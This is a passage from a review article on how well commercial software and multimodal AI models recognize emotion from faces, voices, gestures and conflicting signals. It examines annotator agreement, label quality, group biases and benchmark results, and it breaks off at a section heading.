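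Hu and Choi make a stronger claim about the continuous scales, inferring that disagreement among annotators sets a natural ceiling on performance. Annotators agreed much better on valence (alpha 0.680) than on arousal (0.304) or dominance (0.271). Hu and Choi's best system, a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.3-70B, showed the same pattern, with concordances of 0.78, 0.47 and 0.44. But an earlier system in their comparison reached 0.74 on arousal and 0.60 on dominance, so 0.47 can't be the ceiling for arousal. A likelier cause of the low scores is that their models received the sound only as verbal descriptions of volume, pitch and speed, which Hu and Choi acknowledge as a weakness.

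The averaging formula that Cowen and colleagues applied to viewers' faces gives a rough idea of where the ceiling is. If alpha is treated as the share of variation that one annotator's rating captures, three annotators together capture

$$\frac{3 \times 0.304}{3 \times 0.304 + (1 - 0.304)} = 0.57$$

A system that perfectly predicted the average of everyone's judgements would then have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.57} = 0.75$ with a label based on three people. This limit would rise with more annotators per utterance.

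### When people prefer the model's answer

If labels are unreliable, a system may lose points for answers that people would accept. Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025) checked about 500 answers that had been scored as wrong on image datasets such as FI, from models including GPT-4o, in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*. When the model had confused a pleasant emotion with an unpleasant one, human raters preferred the dataset's label. When the two answers were close in both valence and arousal, as fear and anger are, raters preferred the model's answer more often than the label. So some recorded errors are probably faults in the labels, mostly where the two emotions are similar.

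Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026), in *MultiEmo-Bench*, blame FI's yes-or-no question. A worker who said yes to anger may have felt fear more strongly but was not asked about it. The researchers took 10,344 images from FI and EmoSet, a larger dataset built in a similar way, and had 20 people per image mark every emotion they felt. Images originally labeled "anger" received an average of 4.8 votes for anger and 7.2 for fear. Some of these images may have been labeled "anger" because they show an angry person, whom viewers find frightening.

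The most common new answer matched the old label for 48% of images. Chen and colleagues picked about half the images because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed with the label, so this figure doesn't estimate how many labels in FI and EmoSet are wrong. They also took 120 images on which the old and new labels differed and asked 50 people about each. People chose the new label in 57% of these judgements, the old one in 30%, and both or neither in the rest.

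GPT-5 had the highest score of the 11 models tested, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Its score rose from 44.5% on the old labels to 51.1% on the new ones, but almost half of this gain came from allowing more than one correct answer when emotions tied for first place. With a single correct answer per image, GPT-5 scored 47.9%. Better labels explain a few points of its shortfall, but about half of its answers still didn't match them. These misses are weaker evidence of error than they might seem, because fewer than half the images had an emotion that more than ten of the 20 people marked.

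People sometimes prefer experts' labels to a model's. *EmoNet-Face* (2025), which introduces a set of computer-generated portraits, reports a blind comparison between experts' labels and the output of its own classifier, Empathic Insight Face Large. The experts' labels won 71% of 999 judgements. Bhattacharyya and Wang had looked only at items where the model and the label disagreed, which is where bad labels are most likely to turn up.

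### Predicting an average

The most impressive agreement between a model and human raters is with the raters' group average. Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, gave 730 pictures from GAPED, a psychological image collection, to GPT-4 Turbo. The pictures show subjects such as babies, landscapes, snakes and mistreated animals. Sixty psychology students had rated them from 0 to 100. The model rated each picture ten times, and its average correlated with the students' average at 0.87 for valence and 0.72 for arousal.

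Much of this correlation comes from easy contrasts. The pleasant pictures averaged 90 for valence and the mistreated animals 21, so a model can get a high correlation just by telling these two groups apart. GPT-4 Turbo did worse on finer distinctions. When it had to label each snake picture negative, neutral or positive, it matched the students on 57%, while always answering "neutral" would have matched on 59%. For arousal across all pictures, its three-way accuracy was also 57%, and always answering "stimulated" would have scored 59%. The researchers tested no other model.

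Predicting an average is also easier than predicting one person's rating, for the same reason that many faces told Cowen and colleagues more than one. Let $s$ be the share of the variation in individual ratings that depends on the picture. If the model's errors have nothing to do with viewers' personal quirks, then

$$r_{\text{individual}} = r_{\text{average}} \times \sqrt{s}$$

If $s$ were one half, for example, a correlation of 0.87 with the average would become 0.62 with an individual. The study did not test this, and GPT-4 Turbo had no information about any viewer. It estimated what a picture usually makes people feel, which is useful for choosing pictures for an experiment.

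### A change of measure

Even when researchers score the emotion in every sentence of a text, they must still decide how to combine the scores. Kim (2026), in *Robust to Which Measure?*, describes a study of 351,734 accounts of relationships that tested whether more complex stories are also more emotional. Kim tried three ways of summarising the valence of a story's sentences. Suppose one story has four sentences with valences of +0.8, −0.8, +0.2 and −0.2, and another has four sentences at +0.3:

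| Measure of intensity | Mixed story | Mild story | Correlation with complexity in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valence, ignoring its sign | 0 | 0.30 | −0.061 |
| Average size of each sentence's valence | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.186 |
| Root mean square | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.220 |

In the first measure, joy and misery cancel out, so the turbulent story counts as the less emotional one. The other measures count it as the more emotional one. In the study, the choice of measure changed the sign of the correlation between complexity and emotional intensity. All three correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for less than 5% of the variation, so none of them supports much of a conclusion. But someone who had used only the first measure could have reported that complexity and emotional intensity are practically unrelated, and more data would not have corrected this.

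### Proposed remedies

One proposed way to make labels more faithful is to accept more than one per item, as MultiEmo-Bench does when emotions tie. Ben Khalifa and colleagues go further and have a language model judge whether each emotion is plausible for a line of dialogue. Accepting several answers stops systems from losing points for reasonable ones, but it also makes the test easier. Random guessing among eight emotions is right 12.5% of the time if one answer counts and 37.5% if three do. Labels are also still limited to a fixed list of emotions. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports removing annotators' free-text "other" answers so that the data would fit eight categories, and warns that this can make disagreement look smaller than it was.

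Keeping the whole distribution of votes preserves more information than keeping only the winner. If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the label becomes 0.6 joy and 0.4 surprise. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between these shares and the system's probabilities. A system that gives joy a probability of 1 scores $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$, and one that gives 60% joy and 40% surprise scores a perfect 0. When Giordano and colleagues trained classifiers on vote shares instead of winners, the average Brier score improved from 0.236 to 0.162. The classifiers' single best guesses hardly changed, so the improvement came from better predictions of when listeners would disagree. That could matter more than another point of accuracy to a company deciding whether to act on a system's output.

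Vote shares are imprecise when few people vote. In MultiEmo-Bench, shares from 20 people correlated at 0.84 with shares from 193, and shares from five people would be much rougher. Many datasets also publish only the winning label. *VoxEmo* (2026), a collection of speech tests, could analyse vote shares for just five of its datasets.

With an open vocabulary, annotators and systems can use any word, so they can label the refund customer "frustrated". But scoring becomes harder, because someone must decide whether "annoyed" matches "frustrated". Bhattacharyya and Wang assigned each free answer to the most similar word on the dataset's list, and every model did worse than when it could see the list, though this may be partly due to the matching. Finer vocabularies also give people more ways to disagree. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when four psychology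 experts rated the EmoNet-Face portraits on 40 emotions, their pairwise agreement averaged only about 0.20.

Votes and vocabularies still describe what observers perceive. If a company says that its software detects what customers feel, the customer's own report is the appropriate label. Self-reports are expensive to collect. They are also imperfect, since people forget, make their motives sound better than they were, or lack a word for their state. Timing would also matter in the refund call, because a customer who fills in a survey after the money has arrived may remember being much calmer than they were.

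## How well machines read emotion in faces

Companies were selling software that assigns emotions to faces well before language models could process images. When researchers tested those products around 2020, the best did as well as people on posed, intense expressions, but most did worse on spontaneous or subtle ones. Newer systems score higher, but researchers still test them mostly on acted faces. In almost every test below, the label records the emotion someone posed or observers perceived, not what the person felt.

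### Eight commercial products

In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) ran eight products on 937 short videos. In 467 of them, people posed one of the six basic emotions. The other 470 showed students at the University of Texas at Dallas watching emotional scenes from films and television. Each product scored every frame, and the researchers took the emotion with the highest total as the product's answer. Fourteen people watched the same videos and chose one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion" for each.

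The human observers were right 72% of the time, and the products 54% on average. Emotient's Facet did best, at 62%, but it was no longer sold because Apple had bought the company. FaceReader 7.0 scored 57%, Microsoft's service 53%, and Affdex, from the company Picard co-founded, 50%. CrowdEmotion's FaceVideo came last, at 48%. The two best products came close to the human observers on the posed videos, but most products did worse on the spontaneous ones.

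Fourteen observers is a very small sample, and another fourteen might have done noticeably better or worse. The published margin of error, 71.7% to 73.2%, is narrow only because the observers made about 13,000 judgements between them. The labels for the spontaneous expressions are also weak, because the database's creators assigned them by their own judgement and nobody had validated them. These labels give human observers an advantage because they are themselves human impressions of the face. But the observers could also lose points by choosing "no/other emotion", which was never correct and which the products could not choose.

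The spontaneous set is also unbalanced. Of its 470 clips, 196 are labeled happiness, 119 disgust, 101 surprise, 38 sadness, 13 fear and only 3 anger. A program that always answered "happiness" would be right 42% of the time, compared with 17% on the posed set. Three clips are too few to show whether software recognizes anger, the emotion most relevant to a complaints line.

Researchers often deal with imbalance by reporting unweighted average recall, which *OpenAHBU* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, defines as

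$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{TP}_c}{N_c}$$

Here $C$ is the number of emotions, $N_c$ is the number of clips labeled with emotion $c$, and $\text{TP}_c$ is the number of those clips that the system classifies correctly. The program that always outputs "happiness" has a recall of 100% for happiness and zero for the other five emotions, so its unweighted average is 17%. Weighted average recall counts every clip equally and is the same as accuracy.

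Dupré and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Yitzhak and colleagues with CERT, the software from which Facet developed. On intense, stereotypical expressions, CERT was right 89% of the time and people 88%. On subtle expressions, people's accuracy fell to 79% and CERT's to 21%, which would be close to guessing if the test used the usual six emotions. A product can therefore match people on intense expressions but misread most subtle ones, which people find only slightly harder. CERT is long obsolete, so the 21% doesn't show how well current systems perform, but a test with only intense expressions would still miss this kind of failure.

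### Studio photographs and film stills

*Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021) compared three products on two kinds of image, using seven emotion categories, including neutral. The standardized images were 1,246 photographs of people who faced the camera in good light and posed prototypical expressions. The non-standardized images were 1,387 stills from films such as *Harry Potter*, with varied lighting and head positions.

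| Product | Accuracy on standardized photographs | Accuracy on the stills it processed | Stills left out | Accuracy if left-out stills count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 8.0 | 97% | 31% | 74% | 8% |
| Microsoft Azure Face API 1.0 | 81% | 57% | 20% | 45% |
| Face++ 3.0 | 79% | 32% | 0.5% | 32% |

FaceReader lost so many stills partly because the researchers followed a recommendation to discard images on which it had rated its own face detection as poor. Discarding bad images is sensible, but it means that the 31% and the 57% refer to different stills. A company that needs an answer for every customer would get results closer to those in the last column.

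The researchers also asked 101 people to rate the images, and compared how well the people's ratings and the products' scores separated correct emotions from incorrect ones. FaceReader did better than people on the standardized photographs, while Azure and Face++ did worse. On the film stills, Azure and the people did about equally well, and both did much better than FaceReader and Face++. People did better than all three products on anger and fear. Azure recognized only 3% of the fearful faces, and FaceReader recognized none. Azure usually fell back on "neutral", which was correct only 38% of the time.

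Prior training may have helped FaceReader with the standardized photographs. Lewinski (2015), in *Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral*, reported that the developer had trained an earlier version on the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces. This collection supplied about two fifths of the photographs in the 2021 test. Lewinski found that the earlier version recognized 90% of neutral faces, compared with 59% for people. The software also outperformed people on a collection that was not in its training data, and Lewinski concluded that prior exposure did not matter. But going by the published test statistics, the software's advantage was about 1.9 standard deviations on the photographs used in training and 1.2 on the others, so exposure may explain part of the advantage, though certainly not all of it.

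The film stills show actors' expressions, not everyday behaviour. Trained coders labelled them from scenes that a program had found by searching the subtitles for emotional words. A single frame may not show what made the scene frightening or disgusting. People in the 2021 study chose anger more often than disgust for the stills labelled "disgust", so some of the errors may come from the stills or their labels.

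### Newer purpose-built models

Purpose-built models have improved considerably since then. Many researchers test them on DFEW, which *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026) describes as 16,372 "in-the-wild" clips from about 1,500 films. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a systematic review, lists an accuracy on DFEW of 54% for C3D, a video network from 2015, and 74% for PE-CLIP, a model from 2026. On FERV39k, which has the same number of categories but more varied scenes, the same two models score 32% and 51%. PE-CLIP's drop of about 23 percentage points between the two datasets is slightly larger than its lead of about 20 points over C3D on DFEW.

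The 74% also excludes the clips that people found hardest. Ten annotators labeled each DFEW clip, and *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) reports that the standard test uses 11,697 clips, each with at least six annotators in agreement. The test leaves out more than a quarter of the collection. All ten annotators agreed on only 3,114 of the test clips, so a model's answer may be scored as wrong even though it matches what one or more annotators chose.

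Happiness remains the easiest emotion for machines to recognize. *Beyond Universality* (2026) reports an unweighted average recall of 64% on DFEW for a model called CA-FER. In one of the five rounds of testing, the model recognized 85% of the happy clips, 68% of the angry ones and 65% of the sad ones. It often confused neutral faces with surprised or angry ones.

Software on a phone can now beat some human raters at recognizing emotion in posed expressions. *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices* describes a method using Apple's face tracking that was right 68% of the time, while three people averaged 59%. However, the three people hardly agreed with one another, which makes them a poor benchmark.

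Scores are much lower when the label is the emotion researchers tried to induce. In *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, ten psychology students and staff from the researchers' laboratory watched videos of people in whom the researchers had tried to induce fear, disgust, amusement, sexual desire or a neutral state. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judges recognized 44% of the disgust and neutral videos and 33% of the amusement videos, and a classifier did about as well. For fear and sexual desire, the classifier did better than chance but the judges did not. People may therefore have outperformed software in the 2020 comparison partly because the labels recorded other people's impressions.

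### General models on photographs

Multimodal models can classify facial expressions without special training. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 11,072 photographs from four datasets, with the possible emotions listed in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 62%. LLaVA-Next-34B, an open model, scored 61%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57%, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o 23% each. The test does not cover the models Google and OpenAI have released since.

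The two OpenAI results are hardly a measure of emotion recognition at all. The researchers found that these models tended to answer "neutral" when a photograph was blurry. Suppose a program answered "neutral" every time and was right for 22.9% of the photographs. Its precision for that category would be 0.229 and its recall 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.229 \times 1}{0.229 + 1} = 0.37$$

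GPT-4o's F1 for neutral was 0.37, so it must have labeled nearly every photograph neutral. GPT-5 did almost the same, with an F1 of 0.36 for neutral, 0.16 for happiness and less than 0.05 for every other category.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.82 for happiness, about 0.6 for surprise, neutral and sadness, 0.49 for anger, just over 0.4 for fear and disgust, and 0.09 for contempt. The best accuracy was 79% on the RAF-DB dataset but only 48% on a subset of the film stills that Küntzler and colleagues had used. Azure had scored a similar 45% on the full set of stills. The general models of 2025 were apparently not much better than a commercial product of 2021 at reading a face from a single film frame.

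Training on faces raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 54% to 69%. Zhang and colleagues trained it first on about 230,000 faces with written explanations, then on about 360,000 with rewards for correct answers. The resulting model, UniFER-7B, gives explanations that deserve some suspicion because of how its training examples were made. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them after being given the correct label and rules linking emotions to expressions, such as anger to frowning, wide-open eyes and a downturned mouth. UniFER-7B therefore learned from explanations that justified known answers by appealing to stereotyped expressions, which often don't appear in spontaneous emotion.

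A model can also score low because of how researchers word the prompt. The creators of the EmoNet-Face portraits told models to list exactly 25 emotions for each face, so a model that detected three had to invent 22. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance under this instruction. With a different prompt that set no fixed number, its agreement with the experts was 0.43 on the five emotions they judge most consistently, close to the 0.47 between two experts.

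The same study then asked eleven small open models one yes-or-no question per emotion, and used the probability of "yes" instead of a written answer:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Gemma 4 12B left elation off its written list for one portrait, though three of the four experts had marked it. The model's probability of "yes" for elation was only 1.1%, but this was higher than for 84% of the portraits. Comparing probabilities across portraits in this way raised the eleven models' average agreement with an expert from 0.43 to 0.55, so their outputs contained information that their written answers left out. However, the faces were computer-generated, and the method added only three percentage points of accuracy on real photographs of posed expressions.

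### Reading the Mind in the Eyes

GPT-4o did badly on whole faces but has beaten most people on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which shows only the eye region. The test has 36 photographs, each with four words for what the person might be thinking or feeling. According to *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, people normally get 26 to 30 right.

Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, ran GPT-4o on the test 100 times in February 2025. It averaged 90%, or about 32 photographs correct, compared with 71% for 17,680 people. On a newer, multiracial version, GPT-4o averaged 83%, compared with 62% for 9,295 people. In half of the runs, however, the prompt included ten example images from the test with their correct answers. Without the examples, GPT-4o scored 89% on the original version and 81% on the newer one, which still puts it in roughly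 the top tenth of people.

The format probably explains much of the difference from the 23% on whole faces. The eyes test offers four options instead of seven or eight, and GPT-4o can't answer "neutral" for every photograph. Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* that a forced choice can inflate scores and that still images lack the complexity of real interactions.

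Memorized answers are another possible explanation. Schmeidel reports in *An accurate and inclusive test of mindreading* that the original photographs came from British tabloids of around 1995, and that other publications had cited the test more than 7,500 times by February 2024. The items and their answers could easily be in a model's training data. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) addressed this by also using the multiracial version, which first appeared online in April 2024. OpenAI says GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, and the model still beat 400 people on the new items.

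The scores from Akben and colleagues also make it unlikely that GPT-4o beat people mainly because it had memorized answers. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored eight percentage points lower on the newer test than on the original, and people scored nine points lower. If GPT-4o had relied heavily on remembered answers, its score should have fallen much more than theirs. Memorization may still have raised its score on the original test a little.

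A better objection concerns the test itself. *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*, which introduced the newer version, points out that nobody knows what the people in the original photographs were thinking. A correct answer therefore means agreeing with the test's creators. *A multi site psychometric evaluation* (2026) reports that for a quarter of the items, people rated a wrong word about as fitting as the right one. Scores also depended on how well people knew the words, which may favour a language model.

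When Strachan and colleagues turned the photographs upside down, people's accuracy fell by about 15%, but GPT-4o's fell by more than half. On the multiracial version, GPT-4o did worse than guessing. This weakness matters little in practice, since customers' faces rarely appear upside down on video calls. But GPT-4o's errors were also far more consistent than people's. With inverted photographs, for example, it kept choosing "scared" for eyes whose correct label was "threatening".

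When Akben and colleagues let groups of 5 to 90 people vote, the estimated accuracy of the winning answer was 99.8% on the original test and 96.0% on the multiracial one. Votes among repeated runs of GPT-4o reached only 95.9% and 92.4%. Running the same model 90 times is much less useful than asking 90 people, because the runs tend to repeat the same mistakes, which voting doesn't cancel out. Both eyes-test studies covered only GPT-4o, so they don't show whether newer models such as GPT-5 make the same mistakes.

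### Differences between groups

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of people. In the experiment by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4o was more accurate on White faces than on other faces, while the human participants showed no significant difference. The researchers ran the model 200 times on the upright photographs, but every run used the same 37 items, so a few unusually hard photographs could produce much of the gap. More runs on the same items would not reveal this.

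*Not in My Face* (Mattioli and Cabitza, 2024) cites an older analysis of photographs of professional basketball players, in which commercial software from Face++ and Microsoft tended to assign more negative emotions to Black players than to White ones. This shows a difference in error only if the players' expressions were similar. Still, such a bias could do harm if police or security staff used the software to look for aggression. The better-known finding that face analysis works less well on darker skin comes from software that classifies gender, as Küntzler and colleagues note, so it is only indirect evidence about emotion recognition.

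Culture can matter even more. Cowen and colleagues trained a network on American faces, and it failed on Japanese faces until they rescaled the expressions. FaceReader scored 97% on standardized photographs from four European collections, so that figure may not hold elsewhere.

The tests provide little evidence about the effect of age. The students in the spontaneous videos of 2020 were aged 18 to 25, the people in the posed videos 18 to 45, and those in the Karolinska photographs 20 to 30. The film stills cover more ages, but the study did not report results by age. These tests therefore don't show how well the products work on a 75-year-old. Software trained on younger faces might mistake wrinkles for a frown.

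None of the studies above reports accuracy for disabled people. Someone with facial paralysis or Parkinson's disease may move their face very little, whatever they feel. Software that labels a face "neutral" when it detects little movement would probably often be wrong about their emotions.

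## How well machines read voices, bodies and mixed signals

A person whose face hardly moves may still have an expressive voice, and a phone caller's face can't be seen. Software that also processes voices, gestures and words could in principle detect emotions that software limited to faces would miss. In short acted clips, Google's early 2025 models recognized emotions from voices about as well as people did, and from gestures somewhat less well. Most models become less accurate when words, voice and picture conflict, and they tend to rely more on the words than on the picture.

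### Acted gestures and voices

Piterman and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before analysing their main data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. In February and March 2025 they tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2 Flash and an experimental Gemini 2 Pro on clips of professional actors from Britain. Thirty-six silent videos showed actors only from the neck down, expressing 18 emotions through gesture and posture. In 42 sound recordings, actors expressed 21 emotions in meaningless sentences, so only their tone could convey them.

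For each clip, a model chose from six options: the emotion the actor meant to convey, four other emotions and "none of the above". Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. Each model answered 20 times per clip. The human scores come from two studies, published in 2016 and 2019, in which 1,231 people judged gestures and 427 judged voices.

| | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 2 Pro |
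|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, all | 77.1% | 60.1% | 64.7% | 71.4% |
| Gestures, positive | 76.0% | 64.3% | 79.6% | 85.4% |
| Gestures, negative | 77.0% | 53.3% | 50.8% | 58.8% |
| Voices, all | 45.2% | 35.7% | 45.4% | 47.1% |
| Voices, positive | 44.9% | 35.7% | 56.8% | 52.9% |
| Voices, negative | 45.7% | 38.5% | 42.7% | 43.9% |

People did better than all three models on gestures. The two newer models did about as well as people on voices, where the difference between 45.2% and 47.1% is not statistically significant.

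Piterman and colleagues expected the models to do better on voices than on gestures, but report that they did worse. People's scores also dropped from gestures to voices, by 32 percentage points compared with 24 for Gemini 2 Pro, so the voice clips were probably just harder. The researchers had kept only clips that between 40% and 95% of earlier participants recognized. If every voice clip scored at least 40% and the average was 45%, most must have been close to the bottom of that range. Gemini 2 Pro therefore matched people on recordings that people usually got wrong.

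The gap on gestures is also less certain than it looks. The published tests treat a model's 720 answers as independent, but these came from only 36 clips, and the models often repeated themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, always labeled the happy gestures "surprised", while the two newer models always got them right. If a model gave the same answer to a clip all 20 times, the standard error of its accuracy $p$ would depend on the number of clips:

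$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.714 \times 0.286}{36}} = 0.075$$

That corresponds to a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a different set of 36 gestures could erase or double the six-point gap between Gemini 2 Pro and people. The researchers found no significant difference among the three models, although gesture scores ranged from 60% to 71%.

The clips also leave out much of what makes everyday behaviour difficult to read, because the actors followed standardized scripts and performed the gestures at high intensity. Wu and colleagues note that few studies have used language models to read body movement, so there is little to compare these results with.

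### The bias towards positive emotions

Gemini 2 Pro recognized 85% of the positive gestures but 59% of the negative ones, a gap that Piterman and colleagues call a positivity bias. People recognized positive and negative gestures equally well, and identified 77% of the negative ones.

Gemini 2 Flash and Gemini 2 Pro also did better on positive voices than on negative ones, but they were about as good as people on the negative ones. The gap came from the positive voices, where they scored higher than people, though only Gemini 2 Flash's lead was statistically significant.

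Positivity bias in this sense is a difference in accuracy, not a tendency to label distress as happiness. In most of the errors the researchers describe, the models confused one negative emotion with another. They often labeled sad gestures "disgusted" and frightened ones "ashamed", and two of them often labeled angry gestures "disgusted". They did worst on "hurt", which no model ever recognized in a gesture. The two newer models labeled hurt gestures "surprised" or "unfriendly", and Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled them "happy" or "unfriendly".

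For a distressed user, these errors have different consequences. If a support app labels a sad person "disgusted", it still has a sign that something is wrong, though it may respond to the wrong problem. If it labels a hurt person "surprised" or "happy", it may not respond to the distress at all. Piterman and colleagues warn of a chatbot that answers a trembling voice with misplaced optimism, and of a screening tool that misses the flat voice of a depressed patient. They tested neither situation, and they used recordings of actors, not patients.

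Their totals do contain a hint about flat voices. The researchers left the neutral clips, two per type, out of the main comparison of positive and negative emotions, but the overall scores include them. For Gemini 2 Flash, the accuracy on neutral voices works out as

$$\frac{42 \times 45.36 - 14 \times 56.78 - 26 \times 42.69}{2} \approx 0\%$$

The same calculation gives 0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50% for Gemini 2 Pro. All three models recognized the neutral gestures every time. Two recordings are far too few to support a conclusion, but a tool meant to notice flat voices would need to be tested properly on such voices.

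Piterman and colleagues suggest that the most likely cause of the bias is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, because raters tend to reward agreeable ones. Their evidence is that the bias was strongest in the newer models, which they say went through more of this training. This evidence is weak because the newer models differ from Gemini 1.5 Pro in many other ways. The explanation also fits poorly with the errors, since a model trained to be agreeable should label sadness as something pleasant rather than as "disgusted". The researchers propose comparing a model before and after this stage of training, which would be a better test.

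The size of the bias is also uncertain, because there were only 14 positive and 20 negative gestures. If Gemini 2 Pro always gave the same answer for a given gesture, its 27-point difference would have a standard error of up to about 15 points.

### Tone or words

On most recordings of real speech, a model can score well at emotion recognition without using the sound. A transcript is enough to tell that a customer who says "this is the third time I've called and I'm sick of it" is probably angry. A high score on such recordings is therefore poor evidence that a model can interpret tone.

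The meaningless sentences remove this shortcut. The two newer Gemini models chose the right emotion in about 46% of their answers, far above the 17% expected from guessing, so they must have used the sound. Piterman and colleagues offer a further argument, that the models confused emotions that sound alike instead of making random errors. This is less convincing, because a model that simply favoured one answer would also make systematic errors. All three models labeled every "disappointed" voice correctly, but they also labeled every "jealous" and "sneaky" voice "disappointed". With two clips per emotion, at most two of every six "disappointed" answers were right. Despite perfect recall, the F1 score for that emotion can't have been higher than

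$$\frac{2 \times 0.33 \times 1}{0.33 + 1} = 0.5$$

Models that can use tone when the words mean nothing may still ignore it when the words are informative. Researchers can test for this by recording the same words in several tones. On the refund call, the customer might say "thanks for sorting that out" warmly or angrily, and a system that gives both recordings the same label has probably used only the words. Wu and colleagues describe two resources that use this approach. LIME-440K, a training set of about 439,000 partly synthetic recordings, contains identical sentences spoken with different emotions. AEQ-Bench, a test with 1,885 items, checks whether a model's reply changes when only the tone changes.

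WaveMind-Bench, which the survey also covers, applies the same logic to signals from inside the body. It asks models multiple-choice questions about brain recordings and compares their results on real and random recordings. If a model does equally well on both, it is not using the recording. Such checks are especially useful here because physiological datasets are small. Among those Wu and colleagues list, none that uses participants' own reports as labels has more than 40 participants.

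Systems that can process only text need tone described in words, such as "loud, high-pitched, fast". Several methods in the survey use this approach, which takes few resources but leaves out much of the sound. This loss of information probably lowered Hu and Choi's arousal scores on IEMOCAP.

Natural speech is harder to collect than acted speech. Emo-DB, an older collection of acted speech, has 535 clips, and many other collections are also acted. The main exception in the survey is MSP-Podcast, which has 151,654 clips from podcasts, each labeled by at least five people. Those labels still record what listeners perceived rather than what the speakers felt.

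### When the signals disagree

People often say one thing and sound or look as if they mean another. *EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle this with 2,000 clips from a Chinese collection of film and television scenes and 2,000 from a set of English-language YouTube monologues. Each clip has an overall label and separate labels for the words, the sound and the picture. The labels use a five-level scale from negative to positive instead of named emotions. For the English clips, five annotators judged each signal without the other two to produce the separate labels.

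A clip counts as conflicting if at least one signal points in a different direction from the overall label. In one example, a speaker's words are affectionate and their voice is subdued, but their reddened eyes and trembling lips show distress. The researchers also removed signals from some clips. Random guessing among the five levels would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Signals agree | Signals conflict | Signals missing |
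|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| VITA-1.5-8B | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52% | 46% | 43% |
| Video-SALMONN 2-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6-8B | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Video-LLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 24% | 26% | 22% |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by about four percentage points when signals conflicted, and that of the three better open models fell by between five and eight. The two weakest models already scored close to chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Conflict evidently makes the task harder, but it isn't the main problem, because even the best model chose the wrong level for 40% of the clips on which all signals agreed.

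Many of those errors were probably small. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 44% of clips and its average error over the whole test was 0.236, so its average miss was about 0.54. If the five levels are half a point apart on a scale from −1 to 1, that is just over one level. A typical miss would be "weakly negative" instead of "negative", which matters less to a call centre than mistaking anger for satisfaction.

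To measure how much each signal contributes, Sun and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. Let $a$ be the accuracy with a given set of signals, and let $T$, $A$ and $V$ stand for text, audio and video. The contribution of video is then its average gain over every situation in which it could be added:

$$c_V = \tfrac{1}{3}\,[a(V) - a(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{6}\,[a(TV) - a(T)] + \tfrac{1}{6}\,[a(AV) - a(A)] + \tfrac{1}{3}\,[a(TAV) - a(TA)]$$

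Video accounted for a third of the total when the signals agreed, but only 21% when they conflicted. On clips where exactly one signal was misleading, models were right most often when the words matched the overall label, less often when the sound did, and least often when the picture did.

Relying on the words is partly reasonable. The label for the words agreed with the overall label better than the other two separate labels did, so following the text will usually work when a system can't determine which signal is right. It will fail when people choose their words to hide a feeling, as the refund customer might by saying "no, honestly, it's fine". Not all models favor the words. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier test of conflicting signals, CA-MER, in which the models relied too much on sound.

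Part of the trouble with video seems to be technical. A model splits its input into tokens, and a clip produces far more tokens for the picture than for the words or the sound. Many of these show walls, furniture and other things unrelated to emotion, and the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each token influences the answer) is spread thinly across them. Adding the video lowered accuracy, but it raised accuracy when the researchers masked everything except the person. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly.

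They also built a correction called CHASE, a small added network that estimates whether the signals conflict and which are reliable, then shifts the main model's attention accordingly. On conflicting clips, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 48% to 53% for VITA-1.5. Shifting attention at random lowered Qwen's score slightly, so the gain depends on what the small network learned. But they trained that network on 70% of the same collection, including the labels that show which signals were misleading, so some of the gain may come from learning these annotators' habits. On clips whose signals agreed, Qwen's accuracy rose by one point, but its F1 score fell from 44% to 40%. CHASE also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to Gemini.

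### When signals are missing

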